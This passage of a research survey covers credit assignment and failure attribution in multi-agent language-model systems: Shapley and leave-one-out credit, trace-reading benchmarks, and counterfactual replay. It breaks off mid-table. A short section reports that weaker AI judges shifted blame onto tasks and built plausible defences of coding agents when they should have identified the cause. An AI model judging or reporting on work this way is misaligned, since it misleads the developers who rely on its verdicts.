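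Leave-one-out is a reasonable way to find a bottleneck with less computation. Lu and colleagues found that it usually ranked agents in a similar order to the Shapley value, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, while using 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens (the units of text that models process). It was also about as good at picking which agents to change. The correlations fell to between 0.10 and 0.50 on a set of office tasks where two agents had the same role, which suggests that leave-one-out is a poor way to judge components that back each other up.

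### From difference rewards to teams of language models

Training needed a way to assign credit long before there were language-model agents. If every member of a team learns from the team's total score, a member that did nothing useful learns that its behaviour was good. In 2001, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed difference rewards, a form of leave-one-out credit that replaces the agent's action with a fixed default. Each agent's reward is the team's score minus the score the team would have had if that agent had taken the default action.

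COMA, a training method that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, compares an agent's action with what that agent tends to do, instead of with a fixed default. A second model, called a critic, predicts the team's score for each action the agent might have taken while the others' actions stay the same. The agent's credit is the predicted score for its actual action minus the average predicted score across its possible actions, weighted by how likely it was to take each. In the payment example, A's credit is still zero. If H approves 99 payments in 100 whatever they look like, H's credit for the loss is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. That may be a sensible signal for adjusting behaviour a little at a time, but as a measure of blame it assigns almost none to an approver who is consistently careless.

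COMA requires listing every action an agent could take, which is impossible when an action is a whole message, so researchers have developed other methods for language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes one in which a model reads the whole conversation and assesses each agent, and another in which a model writes a program to calculate the credits. Four more approaches show how much "Shapley" credit in practice can differ from the formula.

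*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces **SHARP**, a method for a planner agent that hands sub-tasks to workers, which search the web or run code. Each agent's reward combines the correctness of the team's final answer, the agent's marginal credit and a small bonus for valid tool calls. To find a worker's marginal credit, SHARP hides its contribution and compares the correctness of the team's answers with and without it. This is leave-one-out credit, despite the "Shapley" in the method's full name, so two workers that found the same crucial fact could both get zero marginal credit. The planner's credit is a scaled average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero.

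SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks. The best comparison method, which gave all the agents the same reward for the team's answer, averaged 30.81. Most of the improvement came on MuSiQue, the benchmark that supplied the training questions, where the score rose from 47.00 to 50.76. On FRAMES, it rose only from 37.10 to 37.29. Computing the credits roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained system used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

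*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has self-interested agents estimate their own contributions after a task and then negotiate over the reward. The paper describes averaging over all subsets, but for every subset its formula uses what the agent adds to the full team. Because the weights add up to 1, the result before bargaining is the agent's leave-one-out credit.

**Semantic cooperative games.** Jiang and colleagues avoid rerunning the system. A language model reads one transcript and identifies which agents' statements supported each scored part of the answer. It writes this as a logical formula, such as "(A and B) or C", and the method calculates Shapley values from the formula.

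**Message-level replay.** Chen and colleagues restore a run to the point just before a message, substitute other messages that the same agent might have written, and let the rest of the team finish. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the alternatives. These credits are not shares of the outcome, so they need not add up to any particular total.

### Do better scores show that the shares are right?

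SHARP's higher scores are good evidence that its credits are useful for training, but weak evidence that they are correct shares, because a training signal only has to push agents in a helpful direction often enough. Methods that assign different credits can all do that. Chen and colleagues trained a two-agent team with message-level credits that are not meant to be shares, and it solved 82.8% of a set of 500 mathematics problems, against 74.5% for the better of two comparison methods.

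Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, deliberately divide only half the reward by estimated Shapley value, like a bonus, and share the other half equally, like a base salary. This kept training stable, and they report better results than earlier methods on simulated robots and similar tasks. For the forged payment, their rule would give 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. They prove that no group of agents would do better by leaving, but the proof assumes that a component adds at least as much to a large team as to a small one. That isn't true of A, which adds nothing once B has acted.

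Scoring errors can also make a credit wrong. *Who Deserves the Reward?* gives an example of a "harmful" worker, meaning one whose removal improves the team's grade. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker reported that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that formal parties did not exist yet. Without the worker, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The answer key evidently listed a party name, so SHARP penalised the worker even though its report was correct.

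A more direct check compares the credits with an independent standard. Hua and colleagues did this in a simulated software company whose agents had roles such as programmer and chief technology officer. Their standard combined lines of code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. For a body-mass calculator, the technology officer and the programmer each got 25% of the reward, but their shares under the standard were 5.0–11.7% and 30.9–47.1%, respectively. The match was closer for a painting program. However, the standard depends on chosen weights, such as 27–40% for code, so even a perfect match would show only that two conventions agree.

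Jiang and colleagues ran a cleaner test on 50 medical questions. Three agents worked separately and a program combined their answers, so the researchers could score every subset of agents and calculate exact Shapley values. The table gives the rank agreement with those exact values, where 1 means the same order, and the average error in grading points.

| Method | Rank agreement | Average error | Model calls per question |
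|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1.000 | 0 | 95.9 |
| Semantic cooperative games | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |
| A language model's overall judgement | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out credit | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |

The comparison left out grading criteria on which repeated verdicts disagreed, so the exact values were more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. One of the errors repeats the payment problem. Two agents had each recognised a skin infection, which earned the team 7 points, so each should have received 3.5. The method missed the second agent's statement and gave all 7 to the first. Jiang and colleagues show that one transcript can yield a reasonable approximation of the Shapley value when agents work separately. They do not settle whether the Shapley value is the right target, and they say that for more complicated teams there is no true division to compare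 with.

Chen and colleagues checked their message credits against fresh reruns. With four reruns per message, the correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two sets of 16 reruns. For a critic trained on the same data, it was 0.29. These credits can be right or wrong because they predict the average effect of an agent sending one message instead of another. Even so, the estimates can be too noisy to use. When the researchers ranked alternative opening messages separately on each half of their reruns, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 for a chain of two agents and 0.01 for a chain of ten, where the opening message made little difference to the result.

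### A fair rule or a measurement?

Defenders of Shapley shares can accept most of these points. People often have to divide a bill when no fact determines the division, and a rule that treats equals equally and covers the whole bill is better than letting the most persistent party win. In a simple case from Hua and colleagues, one agent can pay 1 to pull a lever, which lets another gain 10 by going through a door. Without a deal, neither moves. The Shapley value splits the net gain of 9 equally, so the agent that goes through the door pays 5.5 to the one that pulls the lever, and each ends up with 4.5. Both are better off, and neither has to believe that it caused exactly half the gain. The parties can also settle the disputed choices in advance. If two firms supply A and B under separate contracts, a lawyer cannot merge them just to reduce H's bill.

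This is a reason to accept the shares as a settlement, but not as a finding about what happened. Part of the calculation is causal. H's approval determines whether there is a loss, but only after an agent has entered the forged account. An experiment could in principle refute such a claim.

No experiment could refute the weights. A and B get their shares only from the orders in which H comes first, but in the real system H cannot approve a payment that no agent has entered. If the analyst allows only orders that could happen, H completes the loss every time and the shares go back to 0, 0 and 1. A defender can fairly reply that the orders are only a way to weight the subsets and were never meant as histories, but anyone who says this accepts that the weights come from the rule and not from the event.

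For repair, the company can do without the weights, because the table of outcomes already shows which changes would have saved the money.

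## How accurately can a failure be traced from the record of a run?

A company investigating a loss usually has to work out what went wrong by reading a trace of the run, because it seldom knows what would have happened under every combination of actions. Since 2025, researchers have been measuring how well language models diagnose failures this way. They give a model the trace of a failed run, ask it for the responsible agent and step, and compare its answer with a label, usually one that human experts chose.

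### The decisive error

Most of this work relies on a definition that Zhang, Yin and colleagues gave in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run and pick a mistake that agent i made at step t. Replace it with a correct action, keep everything before step t as it was, and let everything after it follow from the correction. If Z changes from 1 to 0, the pair (i, t) is a decisive error. A run can contain several of these, and the earliest then counts as the right answer:

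t* = min { t : correcting the mistake at step t turns the failure into a success }

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step t*.

This amounts to applying the but-for test to each step separately and choosing the earliest step that passes, so the only decisive error in the forged payment is H's approval. But in the original wording, the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which could mean that correcting A's entry also corrects B's later one. On that reading, A's entry is the decisive error.

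Later papers handle this differently. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the system continue on its own from the corrected step, so B can still make its mistake. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for runs that no single correction would fix. For those runs, the decisive error is the step whose correction reduces the failure most.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues' annotators read each trace and judged what a correction would have achieved. They did not rerun the systems to check, so every label is an untested judgment.

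### From 14% to about 50%

The benchmark that came with this definition, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. A program assembled 126 of these systems, each a small team of agents built to answer one question, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs have 5 to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, including one that browses the web and one that reads files.

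Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake. In binary search, it predicts which half of the trace contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half.

The all-at-once method was the most accurate at identifying the agent, at 53.5%, and the step-by-step method was the most accurate at identifying the step, at 14.2%. Random guesses, averaged in the same way, would have scored about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so the best result for steps was barely better than chance. The all-at-once method did worse than chance on steps, at about 9%, but on the Magentic-One runs its answer fell within five steps of the labeled step 43% of the time.

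Methods from August to October 2026 do much better on the same benchmark. The table gives their accuracy in naming the exact step.

| Method | Automatically assembled teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Step-by-step prompt with GPT-4o (2025) | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| DCFA | 53.2% | 24.1% |
| EMFA | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| DuoTrace | 58.7% | 31.0% |

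The conditions differ somewhat. DCFA's figures are its best across six models. It also had access to the correct answer to each question, while EMFA did not. The 2025 figures average runs with and without the answer.

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents **DuoTrace**, which narrows down the trace before a language model judges it. An anomaly detector learns from successful runs what ordinary steps look like. It then scores each step of the failed run by how badly the step fits that pattern, with a penalty if the step fits much worse than the one that triggered it. The most suspicious fifth of the steps and their immediate neighbours go to CORRECT, an existing language-model method, which identifies the agent and step responsible for the failure. Over all 184 runs, the combination's accuracy was 72.3% for the agent and 50.0% for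 the step, compared with 62.5% and 41.9% for CORRECT alone. Averaged the same way as the original 14.2%, the combination's step accuracy would be 44.9%.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents **EMFA**, a method that starts where the failure becomes visible and works backwards through the steps that supplied the information. A language model then goes forward through those steps and marks where an error enters, spreads or gets corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. Together these produce at most four possible causes, and the model judges whether repairing each one would have made the run succeed.

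**DCFA** similarly maps which steps depended on which and compares imagined corrections along the map.

**ReCast** passes the trace through an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and records the model's internal activity at each step, without asking any model for a verdict. A small network, which Jin and colleagues trained on about 2,500 other runs, uses those recordings to rank the steps.

None of the four scores much above a third on the long Magentic-One runs. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' comparison, an earlier method, FAMAS, scores 41.4% on these runs, but it has to rerun the failed task many times. A method can also name the right agent for the wrong reason. The gap between DuoTrace's two overall scores implies that it picked the right agent but the wrong step in at least 22% of runs.

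It is hard to tell how much of the progress comes from better diagnosis and how much from better knowledge of what the annotators wanted. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, numbered the steps in the all-at-once prompt and added a short reminder of the annotators' instructions. In tests that supplied the correct answers, these two small changes raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs from 6% to 24%, about the same as DCFA's best. EMFA also has built-in principles for choosing between suspects, such as when to blame whoever wrote a plan and when to blame whoever carried it out. Its developers got their best results with GPT-4o, and three newer open models did worse in the same framework. Newer models do help with plain prompts. Jin and colleagues got 32.0% and 19.0% from GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, using the step-by-step method.

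ReCast's results on other benchmarks support the same conclusion. After training on part of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, it found the labelled step in 91.4% of the remaining runs. GPT-5.6 Luna, with no such training, found it in 63.6%. Most of the other methods also scored higher on Who&When Pro than on Who&When, so the newer benchmark's runs may be easier to diagnose, but training on a benchmark's own labels also seems to improve accuracy a lot. A company with a new system and no labelled failures should expect accuracy closer to the scores in the table.

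Even weak methods can be useful when their results are combined over many runs. Across all the Magentic-One runs, each of the three original prompting methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. That may be all a developer needs to know to decide which agent to improve first.

### What the missing inputs cost

Who&When's traces record what each agent wrote but omit some of what it read, such as its instructions and the earlier messages it could see. Developers debugging their own system usually have all of this. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* therefore introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs with complete traces. Automatically assembled teams of agents produced 85 of the runs, Magentic-One produced 91, and SWE-Agent produced 44. SWE-Agent is a single coding agent, so the benchmark counts its planning and tool-use modules as separate components.

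The best method that only read the traces was itself an agent, running on GPT-4o. It could scan all the outputs, open the full record of any step, and submit an answer when ready. With the correct answer to the task, or the test results for coding tasks, it scored 65.9% for the agent and 30.3% for the step. Without them it scored 59.1% and 26.1%, which is a better guide to failures in live use, where nobody has an answer key. The researchers then hid parts of the trace:

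| What the method could see | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task, agents or system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The payment example shows why inputs matter. If the log contains only A's entry of a new account number, A may seem to have made the number up. If the log also includes the email A had just read, it shows that the number came from outside the company. In at least 21% of the Who&When failures, the researchers judged, a developer could not reliably identify the component at fault from the outputs alone, and better models would not change that.

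Even with everything visible, the method named the wrong step about seven times in ten. Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One's runs, accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of the trace and 52% for errors in the last third, probably because a bad plan can look sensible until something visibly goes wrong. The 66% accuracy for agents is also less impressive than it sounds, because components that browse the web or edit files caused roughly half of the failures, and always blaming them would be right about that often.

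Results on these traces depend heavily on the set-up. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports that GPT-4o, given the all-at-once prompt and no answer key, had a step accuracy of 22.4% on the assembled teams and 23.1% on Magentic-One. Jin and colleagues used the same kind of prompt on almost the same runs with the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and got 14.9% and 8.2%. A stronger model is unlikely to be worse at reading traces, so differences in how the two groups prepared them may explain the gap.

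### Two rules, two culprits

TraceElephant also defines the right answer differently. Its decisive step is the earliest one from which every feasible way of continuing fails. A mistake that a later checker should catch is therefore not yet decisive, which is why this rule assigns the blame in the payment example to H for missing the agents' mistake.

Suppose a team of agents has to find the year in which a company was founded:

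| Step | What happened | Would correcting it save the run? | Could the run still succeed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The searcher reads "1978" and reports "1987" | Yes | Yes, if the verifier does its job |
| 2 | The writer puts "1987" in the answer, as instructed | Not a mistake | Yes, if the verifier does its job |
| 3 | The verifier, whose job is to check facts against sources, approves the answer | Yes | No |

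Under Who&When's rule, the failure traces to the searcher at step 1, because that is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Under TraceElephant's rule, it traces to the verifier at step 3. If the team had no verifier, the failure would trace to the searcher under both rules, even though the searcher would have done exactly the same thing.

A developer who follows TraceElephant's rule and repairs only the verifier relies on the verifier to catch every future error, because the searcher still misreads dates.

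The inevitability rule also needs a limit. Language models act partly at random, so an agent could nearly always still notice the error by chance, and a literal reading of the rule would move almost every decisive step towards the end of the run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* avoids this by counting only components that are explicitly responsible for checking. The annotator must therefore decide whose job it was to check, which means applying a standard of conduct like the ones that flipped verdicts in Du and Chen's tests. This is easy for an agent called "verifier" and harder for an orchestrator with a vague duty to keep the project on track.

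A real run from Who&When shows how much can depend on an untested guess. The agents had to find which character was missing from a line of code in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8, the web-browsing agent returned an incomplete list of the language's operators. At step 9, the orchestrator passed the list on without checking it. At step 12, the assistant made up a solution from the incomplete list and answered "k". The correct answer was a backtick.

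Wang and colleagues name step 12. They estimate with their method that correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped but not been enough. Someone who thinks a full list would have led the assistant to the backtick should name step 8 instead. Both may accept the same definition and disagree only about what the assistant would have done.

### How certain are the labels?

The three experts who labelled Who&When spent about 84 hours on it. Each was unsure about 15–30% of their own labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed, and the benchmark then scored every answer against a single label.

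Ma and colleagues went back to 29 of the runs and found the label uncertain in 14. They give three reasons, and some runs had more than one:

- **Several attempts in one run (9 runs).** The system made a plan, failed, and tried another plan. Each attempt could have its own decisive error.
- **Shared mistakes (5 runs).** In one, the orchestrator told the web-browsing agent to click a button that did not exist. Instead of reporting this, the agent clicked an unrelated one.
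- **No clear error at the labelled step (7 runs).**

They then compared step accuracy on the two groups:

| Model | 14 uncertain runs | 15 certain runs | All 29 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 44% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 53% | 31% |

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on the runs whose labels were certain, but appears slightly worse over all 29. A benchmark with doubtful labels might therefore rank models in the wrong order, although with so few runs the reversal could be chance. The split between certain and doubtful runs also needs some caution, because Ma and colleagues came to suspect the labels while comparing them with the models' answers. A run may therefore have been more likely to look doubtful if the models had got it wrong. Runs with several attempts are also harder to diagnose. Because they doubted the labels, Ma and colleagues stopped scoring against them and instead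 tested each suspected step by changing it and rerunning the system.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes MP-Bench, a larger project that kept experts' disagreements in its data. Three experts independently reviewed 289 traces and recorded whether each step helped to cause the failure. They could flag as many steps as they liked, and for each one they explained why they flagged it and what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%.

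Some of this disagreement is about strategy. In the paper's main example, two analysts read the trace correctly, but one faults the agents for writing code before searching the web, while the other thinks starting with code is acceptable.

### Do single-answer benchmarks understate the models?

A paper by In and colleagues concludes that models looked bad at this task mainly because earlier benchmarks allowed only one answer. They ran each model three times on MP-Bench and ranked the steps by how many of that model's runs flagged them. They compared this ranking with the experts' using nDCG, which gives more weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for a perfect order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One's traces, where random rankings scored 0.13, and 0.79 on the shorter traces from automatically assembled teams, where random rankings scored 0.31.

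The experts' disagreement is weaker support for this conclusion than it appears, because the 16.2% in MP-Bench measures agreement about every step worth criticising, and experts may agree much more about the most important one. Suppose all three experts flag step 4 as the worst mistake and each adds two minor ones that the others leave out. Together they flag seven steps and agree on only one, or 14%, yet all three would name the same step as the decisive error.

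TraceElephant's annotators had to choose one step and had a rule for choosing it. Before any discussion, their agreement by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. An alpha of 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so on steps they disagreed about 36% as much as random labels would. The annotators agreed fairly often, but they disagreed enough that a sensible answer could well be marked wrong.

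The alpha figures are also hard to assess because *Seeing the Whole Elephant* does not state how many traces had the two or more labels that alpha requires. The three annotators divided the traces among themselves in the first round. High agreement would also show only that people can apply the rule consistently, since all three annotators could blame the verifier when the searcher was also at fault.

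The scores are not comparable either. Exact-step accuracy gives no credit for a correct second choice, whereas nDCG gives partial credit for any flagged step near the top of the list. MP-Bench also used newer models than the 2025 study and pooled three runs of each. Any of these changes could raise a model above chance, even if asking for a single answer was not the cause of the earlier low scores. Models now beat chance on single-answer benchmarks too. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 19.0% on Who&When's Magentic-One runs, compared with about 6% for random guesses in the same tests. A fairer comparison would score one model's answers to one set of traces both ways.

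The 15 runs that Ma and colleagues labeled with certainty come closest to a test without doubtful labels. GPT-5 should have done very well on them if doubtful labels were the whole problem, but it missed the right step in almost half. Single labels do make models look worse than they are, as In and colleagues argue, but this evidence doesn't support their stronger claim that the models themselves are not the problem.

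Answers varied more between different models than between repeated runs of one model, and combining models helped. The best mixture of three models scored 0.50 on the Magentic-One traces, against 0.44 for the best single model. A short list of candidate steps also catches many of the errors that a first guess misses, and an engineer can check it with much less work than reading the whole trace. On TraceElephant's automatically assembled teams, ReCast's first choice was right 35.7% of the time, but the labelled step was among its top five 78.0% of the time.

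### Labels and verdicts from language models

Human labels take a lot of time to produce. MP-Bench required about 346 hours of expert work, or 72 minutes per trace. Some researchers therefore have software generate the labels. One method plants a mistake in a run, so the faulty step is known from the start. Another replays a failed run with corrections to see which ones make it succeed. These methods can produce thousands of labelled traces, but the failures may not resemble the ones agents produce on their own.

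*ASCon* suggests that skill at finding such errors transfers poorly between benchmarks. On TracerTraj, which has automatically generated labels, the model identified the agent at fault with 81.0% accuracy and the step with 63.3%. On Who&When, which has human labels, it scored 45.7% and 20.1% without further training, where random guessing finds about 14% of the steps. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and systems, so the labels may not be the only reason for the drop. Some of what ASCon had learned did transfer, since the step accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger language model, rose from 22.3% to 43.5% on Who&When when it received ASCon's predictions along with the trace.

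Language models also judge explanations. For MP-Bench, GPT-5.1 merged the experts' reasons for each step into one text, then graded the models' reasons against it. Most models averaged between 7.4 and 8.3 out of 10. In and colleagues got much the same ranking of models with two other judges. This agreement supports the ranking, but all three judges could still be giving scores that are too high.

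In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang found a bias of roughly this kind. They studied coding agents' failures on benchmark tasks, some of which were the agent's fault and others the result of an ambiguous specification, an unreliable test or a broken environment. People agreed very well about whether the agent or the task was at fault, with a kappa of 0.929 (another scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement may have been so much higher than in TraceElephant because this question is much coarser than asking for the exact step.

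Hu and colleagues then tested three models as judges, giving them the text alone, read-only files, or a sandbox where they could run the code and tests. The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox, reached a kappa of 0.833. Running code helped some models more than others. The weaker judges blamed the task too often and built plausible defences of the agent instead of finding the cause.

A consistent bias does more damage than random error because averaging over many cases does not remove it. If developers use a judge with this bias to filter training data, they will discard examples of the agent's real mistakes as faulty tasks, and the agent will not learn from them. In the payment example, the judge might blame the forged documents and H's uninformative approval screen, and clear both agents. Everything in its explanation could be true, so an engineer who read only the explanation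 would have little reason to examine A or B.

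## Can rerunning the system with one change identify the cause?

A diagnosis that comes only from reading a trace is a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Counterfactual replay tests the guess in four steps:

1. Restore the recorded run to the point just before the suspected step.
2. Change that step and nothing else.
3. Let the system carry on live from there.
4. Compare the outcome with that of reruns without the change.

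For the forged payment, engineers could rerun the system from just before A entered the forged account and make A enter the supplier's real one. The money would still leave, because B would enter the forged account anyway. Changing one step at a time in a replay applies the but-for test to a working system, so it also identifies only H as a cause, but it lets engineers observe what B does instead of guessing.

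### How DoVer tests a suspicion

Ma and colleagues automated this procedure in DoVer. Long runs often contain several attempts at a task, so a language model first splits the trace wherever the system made a new plan. For each attempt, the model identifies a suspect step and writes an edit that changes only the orchestrator's plan or its instructions to other agents. DoVer then resumes the run from a saved state three times for each edit.

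The published Who&When traces contain messages but no saved states, so Ma and colleagues reran the tasks to collect failures they could replay. The table shows their results for Magentic-One on web-research questions from the AssistantBench and GAIA benchmarks.

| Tasks | Attempts edited | Reruns that succeeded | Suspicion confirmed | Suspicion refuted | Partly confirmed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
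| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 4.2% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 5.1% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 12.7% | 28.6% |

DoVer turned about 18–28% of failed attempts into successes and confirmed or refuted roughly 30–60% of the suspicions. On mathematics problems, with a different agent framework, 49% of reruns succeeded.

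A suspicion counts as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if, in at least two reruns, the agents carry out the edit but make little or no progress. In one refuted case, the model's suspicion was that the browsing agent could not find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to open the file again changed nothing. But a suspicion about a real mistake would also count as refuted if the edit corrected the mistake poorly, so a refutation does not prove that the suspicion was wrong.

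Most inconclusive cases arose because the agents did not carry out the edit. In one, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that. After Ma and colleagues added one and improved PDF handling, DoVer could repair three previously inconclusive runs.

### One failure, several repairs

Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same failure. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives an example. In its benchmark, a model reads a failed run from the simulated back office of an online shop, then chooses one step and one replacement action. The same agent continues from that point five times.

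In one run, an agent handling compensation for late deliveries failed to send the customer a correct email. Nine of the 13 models tested replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five reruns, compared with one of five without the change. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five reruns, compared with none without the change.

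The same pattern appears across 62 failures. Edits at the step that most other models chose raised the success rate by 48.1 percentage points on average, and edits at other steps still raised it by 30.5.

If corrections at steps 34 and 43 can each make the run succeed, the experiment doesn't identify a single cause, so researchers have to add a rule for choosing between them. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), like Who&When, picks the earliest step where a correction works. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, picks the latest step at which making the decision again still changes the outcome, because after that the failure can no longer be avoided. Two investigators could therefore run the same replays, get the same results and blame different agents.

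Shah prefers the latest step because when a run resumes from an early step, the system also makes every later decision again. Suppose step 2 is harmless, but at step 7 the agent makes a reckless choice half the time. If we rerun from step 2, the agent chooses again at step 7 and may choose well, so step 2 can look like a cause.

Shah's rule avoids blaming step 2, but its answer can depend on the number of reruns. It selects the latest step whose measured effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, and with few reruns a real effect at step 7 may not meet that test. Shah checked the method only on small artificial models whose true causes were known. A more direct remedy is to add a control that reruns the system from step 2 without the edit, so that both groups rerun step 7.

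### Repair or luck?

Without such a control, a success after an edit may be due to chance. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how often this could matter. They gave 200 web tasks to three agent frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, and collected the 536 runs that failed. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero.

Even so, plain reruns reproduced the original failure only 67.97% of the time, and all three reruns reproduced it in 41.42% of cases. Luan and colleagues also used their replay system, SymTrace, which records every model response and tool result. To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the agents and feeds them the recorded results up to a chosen point, checking that each new request matches the recorded one. Everything after that point runs live. Replaying runs this way raised the two figures to 80.78%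 and 52.43%.

The restored part matched the record exactly in every replay, so the remaining differences arose after it. But in 71% of cases the restored part contained only two or three events, and nearly the whole run was live. SymTrace's advantage over a plain rerun was 9.8 percentage points in those cases and 25.7 points when it could restore at least nine events.

A rerun that does not reproduce a failure has not necessarily succeeded, since it may fail in another way. Luan and colleagues measured repairs separately on the same failures, which they call SymFail:

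| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Edit a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Retry the whole task with a critic's advice | 3 | 3.73% |
| Retry the whole task after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Retry the whole task without guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
| Edit a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

Software chooses the suspicious step by looking for symptoms such as repeated actions or ignored errors, which a language model then confirms or rejects. The edit gives the agent a list of the symptoms that appeared and a request to reconsider.

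Extra attempts cannot explain the 20.15%, because the whole-task retries had three attempts and the targeted edit had one. Replay alone cannot explain it either, because the random-step edits also used replay. But the random-step and last-step edits contained only a general instruction to check the step again, so the targeted edits differed from them in both location and content. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of finding the right step from the benefit of giving better advice.

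It also doesn't include a rerun from the suspicious step without the edit. If the software tends to flag steps from which agents often recover anyway, some of the 20.15% is luck. The low rates for the other methods make it unlikely that luck explains most of the gain.

Successful runs can also fail by chance when repeated. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. A correct final answer also doesn't prove that anything was repaired. In one task, the system had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. The original run failed because the system lacked weather records. In a plain retry, the system still lacked them but gave the accepted answer, 30%, and acknowledged that it relied on general historical patterns.

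DoVer has the same gap. If an unedited run would recover 30% of the time, at least two of three reruns would succeed about 22% of the time even when the suspected step made no difference, and DoVer would count that as confirmation. Ma and colleagues tried two other methods, which criticised the final answer and asked for a better one, and neither repaired any of 26 failures. That suggests that recovery was uncommon, but neither method restarted from the suspected step. The model that wrote DoVer's edits was also given the correct answer. Its instructions forbade revealing the answer, but an edit could still steer the agents towards the right source.

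Canale and Soulis include the missing control. For each edit, they also replay the agent's own action from the same step five times and subtract the success rate of those replays. With edits from the best-scoring model, Grok 4.7, the agents succeeded in 55.8% of reruns. Subtracting the control left 51.3 percentage points, so luck contributed little. Luck would probably contribute more to reruns of ordinary failures, because Canale and Soulis kept only failures that small models made repeatedly and rarely recovered from.

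Their results also show why the control must start from the same step as the edit. Unedited reruns succeeded 3.5% of the time on average when they started from the first irreversible action in each run, such as a refund, but 27.7% of the time when they started from randomly chosen steps.

Edits can also turn successes into failures. In the compensation case, the agent succeeded in three reruns with its original refund, but failed all five after one model changed the refund at step 42. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) therefore defines an intervention's average effect as the rate at which it rescues failures minus the rate at which it ruins successes. This effect can be negative. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports one set of paired runs with 7 rescues and 11 ruined successes.

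### How many reruns does it take?

Suppose a run recovers in 30% of unedited replays and a correction raises this to 50%. An engineer wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of reruns in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90.2

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The terms in the second bracket measure how much each group varies by chance. Rounding up gives 91 edited reruns and 91 unedited ones.

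Without correcting for multiple tests, comparing 20 suspect steps against one shared control takes 21 × 91 = 1,911 reruns. At a 5% risk of a false alarm per test, 20 harmless steps would produce one false alarm on average. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.02, each group to 172 reruns, and the total to 3,612.

A shared control also assumes that recovery is equally likely from every step, which Canale and Soulis's figures give reason to doubt. If each suspect needs its own control, the total is 3,640 reruns without the correction and 6,880 with it.

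| Design for 20 suspect steps | No correction | Corrected for 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
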